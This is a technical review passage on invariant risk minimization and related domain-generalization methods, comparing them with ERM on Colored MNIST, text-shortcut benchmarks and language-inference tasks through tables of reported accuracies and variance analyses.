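Zhang and colleagues trained nine methods for domain shift on Colored MNIST, each after 0 to 250 passes of ordinary ERM training. Without any ERM training, none of the nine worked well at any of five penalty weights, and IRMv1 reached only 54.0% accuracy, close to guessing. With the best amount of ERM training, IRMv1 reached 68.9%. Too much ERM training could lower a method's accuracy by more than 20 points, and the best amount varied by method.

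Their solution, nicknamed Bonsai, is to collect many useful features before applying any penalty:

1. Train a network with ERM, and divide the training examples into those it classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
2. Train a new network from scratch to minimize the larger of its errors on the two groups. Features that fail on one group are no longer enough.
3. Divide the examples again according to the new network's mistakes, add these groups to the earlier ones, and repeat for a set number of rounds.
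4. Train one final network to reproduce the predictions of all the earlier networks, using a shared representation with a separate linear classifier for each. The shared representation then has to contain all their features.

In Colored MNIST, if the first network uses only color, color is right for every example in one group and wrong for every example in the other. Shape is right for about 75% of examples in both groups. The larger of the two group errors is 100% for a color rule and about 25% for a shape rule, so the second network learns shape without needing environment labels.

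Chen and colleagues propose Feature Augmented Training (FeAT), which needs less computation and keeps training the same representation throughout. Each round adds a new linear classifier. The first term in the training loss is the new classifier's worst error across the full data and the groups that earlier rounds got wrong. The second term penalizes errors that the old classifiers, applied to the current representation, make on examples they used to get right. Bonsai has no such safeguard until its final step, so it can lose useful features along the way.

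FeAT also needs a stopping rule. On Colored MNIST, Chen and colleagues add the new classifier's training accuracy to the accuracy the old classifiers retain, and stop when the total falls below 130%.

| Round | Training accuracy | Retained accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.1% | – | 11.1% |
| 2 | 71.9% | 88.1% | 70.6% |
| 3 | 84.9% | 43.8% | 10.1% |

The network learns color in the first round and shape in the second. In the third, it returns to color and damages what it had learned before, and that round's total of 128.7% triggers the stop. The margin is narrow. In the version of the task with more reliable shapes, the good test results came in rounds 1 and 3 instead.

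### Colored MNIST with frozen features

To compare the features themselves, Chen and colleagues froze each representation and trained only a linear classifier on it. The table gives test accuracies on the original Colored MNIST, along with results for ERM features that could still change during the second stage. The oracle scored 72.0%.

| Second-stage method | ERM features, not frozen | ERM features, frozen | Bonsai features, frozen | FeAT features, frozen |
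|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.3% | 59.8% | 70.3% | 70.6% |
| V-REx | 68.6% | 66.0% | 70.3% | 70.8% |
| ERM | 17.1% | 12.4% | 11.2% | 17.3% |

Richer features raised IRMv1's accuracy by more than 10 points, to within 2 points of the oracle. They barely helped ERM, which still relied on color when the representation also contained shape. Good features and a method for selecting among them were both necessary. Rosenfeld and colleagues' best linear classifier needed data from the test domain, whereas IRMv1 learned a nearly ideal one here from only the two training environments. However, the task has only one misleading cue, which is the easiest case for IRM.

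The gain over ordinary ERM pretraining is probably smaller than 10 points. The 59.8% result had a standard deviation of 4.5 points across runs, and IRMv1 reached 67.3% when it could also change the ERM features. This difference has several possible explanations. IRMv1 may have strengthened a weak shape feature, as the theory predicts for a pretrained network. The ERM network may also have encoded shape in a form that a single linear layer could not use. The comparison was also uneven, because Chen and colleagues tried six lengths of ERM training for the unfrozen networks but took all the frozen features from 150 passes through the data.

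Freezing did not hurt every method. IGA, another penalty method, scored 62.4% with frozen ERM features and 51.2% with unfrozen ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether invariance penalties improve features in general.

Zhang and colleagues had found an even smaller advantage for Bonsai. In their tests, IRMv1 reached 68.9% after ordinary ERM training, 66.5% after Bonsai, and 69.9% on frozen Bonsai features. They chose the settings by test accuracy, which they say favors ordinary ERM training because its results depend heavily on when it stops. A developer without test data might choose a worse stopping point, so much of Bonsai's value could be that it makes this choice matter less. On medical images from a new hospital, frozen Bonsai features helped ERM about as much as they helped IRMv1.

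### How far the theory reaches

A network with linear activations is equivalent to a linear model, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Its input already contains both features, so learning a feature is the same as giving it weight. The argument over ERM depends on learning and weighting being different. In the linear model, shape also reaches its full weight of 1.10 if ERM runs long enough, so the model learns it poorly only if training stops early.

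For nonlinear activations, Chen and colleagues rely on an earlier result that wide two-layer networks behave much like linear models early in training. They sketch how their ERM theorem would carry over but do not give a full proof. They also list feature difficulty and network capacity among the factors their theory leaves out.

In real networks, too much ERM training can hurt the IRMv1 stage that follows. The linear model does not predict this, because in that model more ERM training never weakens the invariant feature. Zhang and colleagues found large drops in performance from this, and Chen and colleagues themselves stopped ERM early on Colored MNIST because longer training badly reduced performance. Memorization is a likely cause. A network that has memorized the flipped labels has little training loss left, so the penalty has little to act on.

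Zhang and colleagues tested the ideal order more directly by first training a network on digits without the color cue, so that it learned to use shape but not color. They then continued training on Colored MNIST with six invariance methods, including IRMv1, each at its largest penalty weight. Test accuracy fell as the networks began to use color. Learning the invariant feature first was not enough, because the penalty did not stop the networks from learning the spurious one afterwards. This also qualifies the claim that these methods rarely learn new features, since the networks learned a spurious one here. Freezing good features prevents this, which may be why IRMv1 did best on frozen Bonsai features.

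Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, offer an account in which order plays no part. They study where training finally settles, using a small model that multiplies two weights for each feature. Let a be how strongly a feature predicts the label, s how much that relationship varies between environments, and μ the strength of weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. One type of invariance penalty removes the feature completely once the penalty weight reaches

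(a²/μ − μ)/s

Suppose μ is 0.1, color has a = 0.7 and s = 0.4, and shape has a = 0.5 and s = 0.04. The penalty removes color at a weight of 12 and shape at 60, so any weight between 12 and 60 keeps only shape. Above 60 the model learns nothing, much like heavily weighted IRMv1. If shape varied more between environments, with s = 0.3, the penalty would remove it at a weight of 8, before color. Other penalties shrink a feature but never remove it at any finite weight. Wang and colleagues put Fishr, which compares gradient variance across environments, in this group.

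The two theories are compatible. In this small model, each feature settles at the same strength wherever training starts. But in the two-feature problem, IRMv1 with a large penalty can settle at more than one solution, including one where the network has learned almost nothing, so the outcome depends on where training starts.

A good starting point may itself be hard to find. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) construct problems in which exhaustive search can identify a single invariant direction from a modest amount of data. They show that no fast algorithm can reliably find it, assuming that a related problem in sparse recovery is as hard as researchers believe. Bonsai and FeAT avoid exhaustive search by using a network's mistakes as a guide, which works on Colored MNIST because the color rule fails on exactly the images where shape is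 still informative.

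## What each method does to the spread of features within a class

ERM learns color faster than shape in Colored MNIST because color agrees with the label more often. Color also varies less within a class, since about 85% of the training images in a class share one color, while only 75% show a digit that fits the label. Features that cluster tightly within each class look reliable. Several methods for domain shift try to tighten these clusters, but whether this helps depends on what causes the spread.

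### Two sources of spread

When environments count equally, the class-conditional variance of a feature φ has two parts:

Var(φ given y) = average over e of Var(φ given y, e) + variance over e of E[φ given y, e]

The first part is the average spread within an environment. The second is the movement of the class mean between environments.

For Colored MNIST, φ is 1 if a cue agrees with the label and 0 if it doesn't. Within a class, φ has the same variance as the cue itself, which is p(1 − p) for a cue that agrees with probability p. Color therefore has a variance of 0.09 in one training environment and 0.16 in the other, an average of 0.125. The mean of φ for color also differs, from 0.9 in the first environment to 0.8 in the second, which adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the variance when the two are pooled.

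| Cue and environments | Average spread within | Movement between | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color, two training environments | 0.125 | 0.0025 | 0.1275 |
| Digit, two training environments | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Color, with the test environment added | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.24 |
| Digit, with the test environment added | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |

Color, the spurious cue, varies less within a class than the other cue in training, so a method that selected for low total variance would choose it. The only sign in the training data that color is unreliable is that its mean shifts between environments, and this shift accounts for just 2% of color's variance. Adding the test environment makes the variance due to the shift about fifty times as large.

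### Why ERM favors tight features

In the Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the best weight on a feature with class means μ and −μ and variance σ² is 2μ/σ². This follows from the log-odds of the first class, which for equally common classes are

log [p(φ given +1) / p(φ given −1)] = [(φ + μ)² − (φ − μ)²] / 2σ² = (2μ/σ²)·φ

When there are several independent features, their terms add together, and each feature gets its own weight. Halving a feature's variance doubles its weight, whether or not the feature is stable.

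Suppose two features both have μ = 1 in training. The stable one has variance 1 and the unstable one has variance 0.25, so ERM gives them weights of 2 and 8. If the unstable feature's mean changes to −1 in a new environment, the combined classifier gets 91% of examples wrong.

ERM treats a shift in a feature's class mean between environments as ordinary noise. With squared error and features that are independent within each class, the weight on a feature is proportional to its mean divided by its total within-class variance, so variance between environments counts the same as variance within them. In Colored MNIST, the shift between environments is the only sign that color is unstable, and it has almost no effect on ERM. It lowers the ratio of the color weight to the digit weight from 2.10 to 2.06.

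### What IRM holds fixed

Across environments, IRM fixes P(Y given Φ), or strictly its average. Within-class spread is a property of P(Φ given Y), which IRM leaves free.

The Gaussian formula shows how much these two conditions can differ. Suppose the classes are balanced and a feature has μ = 1 and σ² = 1 in one environment, but μ = 2 and σ² = 2 in another. The best weight, 2μ/σ², is 2 in both. A feature value of 0.5 gives a 73% chance of the first class in either environment, so the feature satisfies IRM's constraint even though its within-class variance doubles. The shift in the class mean accounts for 14% of the pooled variance, seven times the share for color in Colored MNIST.

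The larger variance does not increase the error here, because the class means are also farther apart. The shared classifier's error is 15.9% in the first environment and 7.9% in the second. Raw variance depends on the feature's scale, so it can be misleading even within one feature. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) normalizes it by dividing the average variance of two classes by the squared distance between their means. By this measure, the spread falls from 0.25 to 0.125.

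*Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example of why this freedom might be useful. The share of patients who smoke can differ between hospitals while the effect of smoking on lung cancer stays the same. Suppose 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers have the disease everywhere, but smokers make up 20% of patients in one hospital and 60% in the other. Among patients with cancer, 71% smoke in the first hospital and 94% in the second. IRM can keep smoking as a feature. A method that required the same distribution of features within each class would exclude it, even though smoking predicts the disease equally well in both hospitals.

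The two conditions are still related through Bayes' rule. If class proportions are the same in every domain, a feature with the same distribution within each class also has the same relation to the label, so matching within classes is the stricter condition. If class proportions differ, neither condition implies the other.

The exact solutions for the two-bit version of Colored MNIST give the spread of each method's predictions. ERM's output is 0.29·digit + 0.60·color and IRM's is 0.5·digit, where digit and color are each coded as +1 or −1. The table gives the results for the class labeled +1, except for the normalized spread, which uses both classes.

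| Property of the predictions | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance within a training environment | 0.242 | 0.188 |
| Movement of the class mean between training environments | 0.0036 | 0 |
| Class mean in training | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Normalized spread in training | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Class mean in the test environment | −0.33 | 0.25 |

IRM's predictions have lower raw variance than ERM's, mainly because they are smaller. Relative to the distance between the classes, though, they are almost four times as spread out. IRM stops the class mean from moving, but it makes the classes overlap more in training. At test, ERM's class mean has the wrong sign, while IRM's has not moved.

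### Methods that penalize spread directly

Other methods do act on P(Φ given Y). Their effect on a spurious feature depends on which examples they compare.

*Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, 2021) proposes penalizing the variance of a model's predictions, or of its loss, among examples that share both a class and an identifier. Two photographs of the same person, for example, have the same identifier but may differ in lighting or posture. Suppose a developer had a red copy and a green copy of each Colored MNIST image, with the same label. Within each pair, the color cue has a variance of 0.25 and the digit cue has a variance of 0, so the penalty would discourage the use of color. If the training images were grouped by class alone, color would have the lower variance. The method doesn't need environment labels, but it needs some groups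 of examples in which only the irrelevant features vary.

Another approach matches the distribution of each class's features across environments. Huh and Baidya's MRI method matches only the average prediction, so it removes the shift in the class mean between environments but does not act on the spread within each one. *HYPO* (Bai, Ming and colleagues, 2024) acts on both. It scales every feature vector to length 1, pulls it towards a prototype for its class, and pushes the prototypes of different classes apart. If every example reached its prototype, the features of a class would not vary within or between environments.

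HYPO pulls each example towards its class prototype regardless of environment, so it treats the two parts of the variance alike, much as ERM does. On Colored MNIST, it would probably cluster examples by color, the tighter cue in the pooled data. It works better when the environments are different styles of picture. On PACS, Bai and colleagues report 88.0% accuracy for HYPO, 85.5% for ERM and 83.5% for IRM. But CDANN, an older method that trains features so that a second network cannot identify their domain within a class, reached only 82.6%, so matching within classes is evidently not enough to explain HYPO's gain. The separation of the prototypes may also contribute.

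The theory behind HYPO comes from *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2021), which defines a feature's variation as the largest distance between its distributions within the same class in any two environments. One way to measure this distance is total variation, the largest difference in any event's probability under the two distributions. By this measure, color's variation in Colored MNIST is 0.1 in training and 0.8 once the test environment is included. The digit's variation is 0 in both cases.

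Ye and colleagues then bound the gap between a model's worst risk in any environment and its worst risk in training. For a linear classifier on the features, the gap is at most a constant times s(V), where V is the variation in training. The expansion function s describes how much variation can grow in new environments. In Colored MNIST, s multiplies the variation by eight. The variation must be measured over every weighted combination of features, because two features can each keep the same spread while the correlation between them changes. If they rise and fall together in one environment and move in opposite directions in another, the spread of their sum changes a lot.

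The bound helps only if features that are stable in training stay fairly stable elsewhere. Ye and colleagues tested this by plotting about two million features from networks trained on Office-Home. Some features that barely varied in training varied a lot in the new domain, so no expansion function fitted all of them. An expansion function did exist for features that scored at least 0.15 on their measure of how well a feature distinguishes the classes. Low variation is therefore a useful sign only for features that also carry information about the label. Color scores well above this threshold in training, at 0.6 compared with 0.5 for the digit, so the threshold does not protect against a strong spurious cue.

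### Entropy and the information bottleneck

The variance penalty in Ahuja and colleagues' information bottleneck covers all examples together, so it includes the distance between the classes as well as the spread within them. In Colored MNIST, each cue takes each of its two values in half of the images, so with values of 0 and 1 the total variance is 0.25 for both:

| Cue | Variance within classes | Variance between class means | Total | Entropy | Entropy given the class |
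|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 0.1275 | 0.1225 | 0.25 | 1 bit | 0.61 bits |
| Digit | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 1 bit | 0.81 bits |

A penalty on total variance or entropy does not distinguish between the raw cues. A penalty on conditional entropy, the uncertainty left in a feature once the class is known, favors color. Here it strengthens the preference that ERM already has, despite the apparent advantage of not penalizing information about the label.

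### The variance of risk

V-REx also penalizes a variance, but it is the variance of the risks, with one number for each training environment:

minimize over f: average over e of Rᵉ(f) + λ·Var(R¹(f), …, Rᵐ(f))

Here m is the number of training environments. A rule that follows color has error rates of 10% and 20% in the two training environments of Colored MNIST, and their variance is 0.0025. This equals the movement between environments in the first table, because a rule's error rate is one minus the rate at which its cue agrees with the label. The digit rule has a 25% error rate in both environments, so its penalty is zero. V-REx ignores spread within an environment as long as that spread leads to the same risk in every environment.

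V-REx and IRM give different results when one environment has harder examples than another. The Gaussian feature whose variance doubles passes IRM's test, but V-REx penalizes it because its error rates differ, at 15.9% and 7.9%. The same can happen with digits if the digit rule errs on 10% of easy digits and 40% of hard ones in both environments. When 80% of digits are easy in one environment and 50% in the other, the rule's error rates are 16% and 25%. V-REx then penalizes an invariant rule for a difference that comes only from the mix of easy and hard digits.

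Wong and colleagues built a version of Colored MNIST in which the rate of flipped labels depends on the digit and the mix of digits differs between environments. They reduced each image to two numbers, one for the digit and one for the color, and calculated the V-REx penalty for a rule based on each. When the mix of digits was the same in every environment, the penalty was 0 for the digit rule and 0.0054 for the color rule. When the mix differed, it was 0.0011 for the digit rule and 0.0004 for the color rule, so the penalty favored the color rule.

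Weighted risk invariance (WRI) addresses this problem by multiplying the loss on each example by how common its invariant features are in the other environment. In the example above, easy digits get a weight of 0.5 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, while hard digits get 0.5 and 0.2. Both weighted risks are then 0.08, so the penalty on their difference is zero. In practice, nobody knows in advance which features are invariant, so WRI estimates their density while it trains the classifier, and this process is not guaranteed to converge.

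The table gives test accuracy on the full images. Wong and colleagues chose the settings with validation data from the test environment.

| Method | Same mix of digits | Different mixes |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.8% | 51.1% |
| IRM | 67.2% | 61.3% |
| V-REx | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| WRI | 75.1% | 74.7% |

IRM also lost accuracy, although its condition allows the mix to change. Wong and colleagues attribute this to limited data. The IRMv1 penalty uses the average gradient over an environment, so a rule that violates invariance on only a few examples can go undetected unless the dataset is large.

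### What experiments have measured

Little published work directly compares the within-class variance of ERM and IRM features. Most experiments comparing the two methods measure something related, such as the calibration of predictions or the position of class means.

Tang and Liu (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Invariant Representation*, report an invariance score of 0.094 for ERM and 0.052 for IRM in one setting, where a lower score is supposed to mean more invariance. To calculate it, they reweight the inputs from each environment to match a baseline environment, average the model's predictions, and take the variance of these averages across environments. The data come from a simulated linear regression similar to the two-hospital problem, so there are no classes and the score cannot measure within-class spread.

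This procedure has a more basic problem. A trained model gives the same output for the same input in every environment. Once the weights make the inputs match across environments, its average prediction is the same in all of them, even if the model relies on spurious features. With exact weights and unlimited data, ERM would therefore also score zero. The difference between 0.094 and 0.052 probably reflects sampling error, inexact weights or the size of the predictions, so it is weak evidence that IRM's features are more invariant. Tang and Liu write that the statistic still lacks theoretical and numerical detail.

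Calibration is closer to what IRM is designed to hold fixed. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Yoshida and Naganuma (2024), in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, reason that an invariant model should be equally overconfident in every environment. They measured expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by confidence and averages the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy. On Colored MNIST, IRMv1's ECE was similar in the training and test environments, while ERM's was clearly worse at test. Increasing IRMv1's penalty weight improved its calibration at test.

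The result did not hold on three other datasets. The table gives the variance of the calibration error across environments, with the error in percentage points. Rotated MNIST contains digits turned by different angles, and IRM Games trains a separate classifier for each environment and averages them.

| Method | Rotated MNIST | PACS | VLCS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.21 | 19.86 | 17.97 | 13.35 |
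| IRMv1 | 3.61 | 23.62 | 65.99 | 31.07 |
| IRM with information bottleneck | 0.17 | 22.10 | 5.80 | 9.36 |
| IRM Games | 4.37 | 16.73 | 6.49 | 9.22 |

IRMv1's calibration varied more than ERM's on all three datasets, and its average variance was more than twice as high. Yoshida and Naganuma stopped training early to keep test accuracy similar across methods, so a difference in accuracy is unlikely to explain this. They conclude that the bottleneck version comes closest to IRM's original aim, although IRM Games had a slightly lower average variance. The differences on PACS are uncertain because ERM's figure had a standard deviation of 17.38 over three runs.

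Equal calibration error is also an imperfect test of invariance. If a model is always 80% confident but is right 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in another, its calibration error is 10 points in both, even though the relation between its predictions and the labels has changed. Calibration doesn't measure within-class spread either, since the Gaussian feature whose variance doubles allows perfect calibration in both environments.

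The same study includes plots of the features that a small network learned on Rotated MNIST. With the information bottleneck, the classes formed similar clusters in the training and test environments, while with IRMv1 the clusters changed between the two. The plots do not include ERM. They also cannot show which method has the lower variance, because they use t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two without preserving the sizes of clusters.

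### Neural collapse

Research on neural collapse measures within-class variance more directly. When a network keeps training after it reaches zero training error on balanced data, the features of each class tend to converge to a single point. The class means also spread out evenly, and each one aligns with the classifier's weights for that class.

If this collapse is complete, both parts of the within-class variance are zero on the training data. This could happen even in an ERM network that used color for most images and memorized the exceptions, so low variance on training examples is poor evidence of invariance. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* proves that, under mild assumptions, the collapse should extend to new examples of the same classes, but these examples come from the same distribution as the training data. *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) finds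 that under domain shift, features move away from the classifier weights of their true class, which reduces accuracy.

Strong collapse may even be a disadvantage. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) compared layers with different degrees of collapse and found that stronger collapse made unfamiliar inputs easier to detect but worsened generalization to them. A feature space that reduces each class to a point has little room for details that might be useful elsewhere. However, high within-class variance in training can also be a sign of a spurious feature. *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that networks trained on biased data often learned a shortcut early and formed a feature space that did not collapse, and that this was hard to reverse later.

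*Neural Collapse Inspired Feature Alignment for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares ERM with IRM in networks trained on digits with colored backgrounds. It measures how far the class means are from the evenly spaced arrangement seen in neural collapse. IRM's class means, like ERM's, did not line up well across environments. This measurement does not cover the spread of features around the means. Poor alignment also doesn't prove that IRM failed, because IRM's condition allows class means to move if the features' relation to the label stays the same.

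Bai and colleagues come closest to a direct measurement, but they compared ERM with HYPO, not IRM. For each of the seven classes in PACS, they measured how much the distribution of features in one training domain must change to match that in another, for every pair of training domains. These distances were much smaller for HYPO than for ERM. For cartoons, the domain left out of training, the evidence is a two-dimensional plot in which HYPO's classes also line up better with those from the training domains.

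Ye and colleagues trained 200 networks for each choice of test domain on PACS, Office-Home and VLCS, using ERM, IRM and three other methods, and calculated the within-class variation of each network's features. Choosing a network for both high validation accuracy and low variation, rather than for validation accuracy alone, raised average test accuracy by 0.6 to 1.7 points. Variation in training is therefore a somewhat useful guide to robustness on these datasets. But they did not publish the variation separately for each method, so their results don't show whether IRM's features varied less than ERM's.

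## Which kinds of shift favour which method

IRM can keep a feature whose distribution changes, as long as the feature's relation to the label stays the same. Sometimes this is true of the whole input. For example, a new hospital may have older patients, while patients with the same records face the same risk at every hospital. The rule ERM is trained to learn is then already stable, and there are no unstable features for an invariance penalty to remove. IRM should have an advantage only when the relation between part of the input and the label changes.

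### How much data each method needs

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compared the two methods mathematically under different kinds of shift. Their target is E[Y | Φ*(X)], the average label given the stable features Φ*(X). Under covariate shift, Φ* keeps the whole input, and both methods approach the target as the data grow. When the label causes some features, or a hidden confounder influences both the features and the label, Φ* must drop part of the input, but ERM keeps using that part even with unlimited data.

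Finite samples rarely satisfy IRM's constraint exactly, so Ahuja and colleagues allow an IRMv1 penalty up to a tolerance ε. The table shows how many examples are enough for each method. N is the number of candidate models, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and ν is how far the model's average risk may exceed the minimum. L and L′ are upper limits on the loss and its derivative with respect to the dummy classifier.

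| Shift | Method | Examples that are enough | Reaches the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | ERM | (8L²/ν²)·log(2N/δ) | Yes |
| Covariate shift | IRM | The larger of (8L²/ν²)·log(4N/δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²)·log(2/δ) | Yes |
| Confounders or effects of the label | ERM | (8L²/ν²)·log(2N/δ) | No |
| Confounders or effects of the label | IRM | (16L′⁴/ε²)·log(2N/δ) | To within √ε |

Suppose L and L′ are both 1, N is a million, δ is 0.05, and ν and ε are both 0.1. Under covariate shift, about 14,000 examples are enough for ERM and about 14,600 for IRM. With confounding, about 28,000 are enough for IRM, while ERM converges to the wrong rule. These figures are upper limits on what the methods need, so confounding may not actually double the number of examples IRM needs. At ε = 0.1, the learned coefficients may still be 0.32 away from the target, and halving that distance takes 16 times as many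 examples.

The result for confounded data assumes that the label is a linear or polynomial function of the stable variables, plus noise with the same variance in every environment. The two-hospital problem violates this assumption because the noise in Y differs between the hospitals. The result also requires diverse environments, and more of them as the number of inputs grows. Ahuja and colleagues later corrected an error in the proof for linear models, but their main findings did not change. *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations* (2022) proves a related guarantee for linear causal models without requiring the environments to be in general position, but the guarantee covers most unseen environments rather than all.

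Ahuja and colleagues tested the theory on four versions of Colored MNIST. For the covariate-shift version, they colored digits at random and then selected images so that color agreed with the label in 90% of cases in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment. They flipped no labels, so the digit still fully determined the label, and neither method had a clear advantage. In the other three versions, the label, a confounder or both influenced the color. IRM did better than ERM in all three, and ERM did poorly however much data it had. But when only a confounder influenced the color, IRM's test error was 45%, slightly better than guessing, compared with 70% for ERM.

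### Three sources of shortcut in text

Grunenwald and colleagues ran a broader test in 2026, with three sources of shortcuts in three text datasets. The tasks were to predict whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, which of four topics an AG News article covered, and whether an IMDB plot description was for a thriller or a romance.

For a label-generated shortcut, the researchers flipped 20% of the training labels and then inserted a word tied to the label, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words like "the". The inserted word matched the label in 70% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other. For confounding, a hidden variable influenced the label, and the inserted word indicated that variable with an error rate of 1% or 10%. For selection bias, they kept mostly examples in which an existing feature matched the label, such as long descriptions of romances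 and short descriptions of thrillers. Matching examples made up 70% of one training environment and 90% of the other. All three shortcuts were completely misleading at test time.

DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model with frozen weights, converted each text into 768 numbers. ERM and IRM trained the same kind of linear classifier on these numbers. The table gives their accuracies.

| Shortcut and dataset | Familiar data: ERM | Familiar data: IRM | Shortcut reversed: ERM | Shortcut reversed: IRM |
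|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated, Amazon | 81.4% | 75.8% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
| Label-generated, AG News | 81.0% | 76.9% | 41.7% | 79.8% |
| Label-generated, IMDB | 81.2% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| Confounding, Amazon | 86.9% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 63.8% |
| Confounding, AG News | 86.2% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 69.9% |
| Confounding, IMDB | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| Selection, Amazon | 84.3% | 78.8% | 54.4% | 72.1% |
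| Selection, AG News | 92.6% | 88.1% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| Selection, IMDB | 79.4% | 71.6% | 20.9% | 70.1% |

IRM gained between 6.9 and 58.1 points when the shortcut reversed, and lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points on familiar data. Whether IRM is more accurate overall depends on how often the shortcut reverses. On AG News with selection bias, IRM lost 4.5 points and gained 8.0, so it would be more accurate overall only if the shortcut were reversed in more than 36% of examples. On Amazon reviews with selection bias, the break-even point is 24%.

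IRM gained over ERM under selection bias in text but tied with it on Colored MNIST, where selection also created the shortcut. The results differ because the digit made the label certain, and text usually doesn't. Suppose the wording of a long plot description suggests a romance with probability 60%, and length alone is unrelated to genre. If the researchers then keep nine examples whose length matches their genre for every one whose length doesn't, the odds of a romance rise from 1.5 to 13.5, a probability of 93%. In the environment with 70% matches, the probability is 78%. The same description now has a different relation to the label in each environment, and IRM can detect that difference. When the input makes the label certain, selection cannot change the odds, and the result is only covariate shift.

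Label noise favoured IRM for the same reason. With label-generated words on AG News, ERM scored 80.7% on reversed data when the training labels were clean, above IRM's 73.3%. Flipping 25% of the labels lowered ERM to 30.9% and raised IRM to 80.5%. On Amazon reviews, ERM fell from 41.2% to 6.1%, while IRM stayed at about 67%.

The confounding results are less certain. In the experiments that Grunenwald and colleagues used to choose the penalty weight, ERM beat the best version of IRM by 0.9 to 3.3 points in all 12 confounded settings. They still describe IRM as consistently better there, and do not explain the conflict with their main results.

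They also varied the gap between the training environments while holding the shortcut's average strength fixed. Small gaps often helped, and accuracy on reversed data tended to rise as the gap widened, much as it had on Colored MNIST. Zhou and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. They define separation by how much the average value of a spurious feature, given the invariant ones, differs between environments. With no separation, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the invariant features. In a simplified model, the number of examples needed is proportional to one over the separation squared, so halving the separation quadruples the examples needed. A few diverse environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones, if they differ in every spurious feature.

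### Biographies and actors' names

Inserted words are easy to control but artificial, so Grunenwald and colleagues also tested an association that already exists in text. Bias in Bios is a collection of about 397,000 short biographies labeled by profession and gender. The researchers paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one, such as physicians with nurses, and resampled the biographies so that the person's gender was the usual one for the profession in 99% of cases in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 0% in the test data. The classifier did not receive gender as a separate input, but names and pronouns often reveal it.

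Averaged over ten pairs of professions, accuracy was 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRM, and IRM did better on every pair. Its gain over ERM was 43.9 points for the five pairs with the most similar biographies and 26.9 points for the five least similar pairs. A classifier is more likely to rely on gender when the professions are hard to tell apart. For attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still below chance.

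This test was also partly artificial, because the researchers flipped 25% of the training labels. Otherwise, words specific to each profession would have been far more informative than gender. In a single run with six professions, ERM still scored 70.6% after the reversal, and only 25.6% of its predictions followed the gender cue.

Actors' names pose a different difficulty because a pretrained model may already associate them with good or bad films. In a set of film reviews called ActorCorr, the researchers changed 5% of the reviews, placing Morgan Freeman's name in positive ones and Adam Sandler's in negative ones. The name always matched the sentiment in one training environment and did so 85% of the time in the other. The test set mixed unchanged reviews with reviews containing a matching or a misleading name. In the table, λ is the penalty weight, and a negative loss means the misleading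 name raised accuracy.

| Measure | ERM | IRM, λ = 10 | IRM, λ = 75 | IRM, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the whole test set | 73.9% | 74.5% | 72.6% | 70.4% |
| Points lost to a misleading name, negative reviews | 22.1 | 17.9 | 12.4 | 14.8 |
| Points lost to a misleading name, positive reviews | 15.1 | 11.4 | −0.1 | −5.1 |

A stronger penalty reduced the average loss from a misleading name from 18.6 points with ERM to 4.9 at λ = 100, but it also lowered accuracy. The 4.9 understates the classifier's sensitivity to names because effects in opposite directions partly cancel. Ignoring sign, the average effect is 10.0 points at λ = 100 and 6.3 at λ = 75. The strongest penalty therefore reduced accuracy without making the classifier less sensitive to names than a weaker penalty did.

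Since both methods used the same frozen features in all these tests, IRM's gains must come from how the classifier weighted them. This fits the frozen-feature experiments on images, where much of the problem was also in the last layer. It also goes further, because IRM found better weights without training on data from the test environment. However, Grunenwald and colleagues chose the penalty weight for the main experiments by accuracy on reversed data, although nearby values mostly gave similar results.

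### Language inference with a trainable network

IRM's advantage was much smaller in an earlier study that trained the whole network. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, studied language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They began with a toy version that used strings of letters. A misleading letter matched the label in 80% of cases in one training set and 90% in another, while the real rule matched it in only 75% because of label noise. In the test set, the labels had no noise and the misleading letter was always wrong. ERM scored 0% and IRM scored 100%.

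They then fine-tuned BERT, a larger relative of DistilBERT, on real sentence pairs. In one experiment they added a token that matched the label in 70% and 90% of training cases. In two others they used biases already in the data. Some wording in the second sentence hints at the label on its own, and pairs that share many words are more often labeled as one sentence following from the other. To build environments for these natural biases, they trained a separate model on only the biased feature and used its predictions to separate examples where the bias helps from those where it misleads.

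| Test data | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Added token, right 80% of the time | 93.5% ± 0.3 | 92.3% ± 0.3 |
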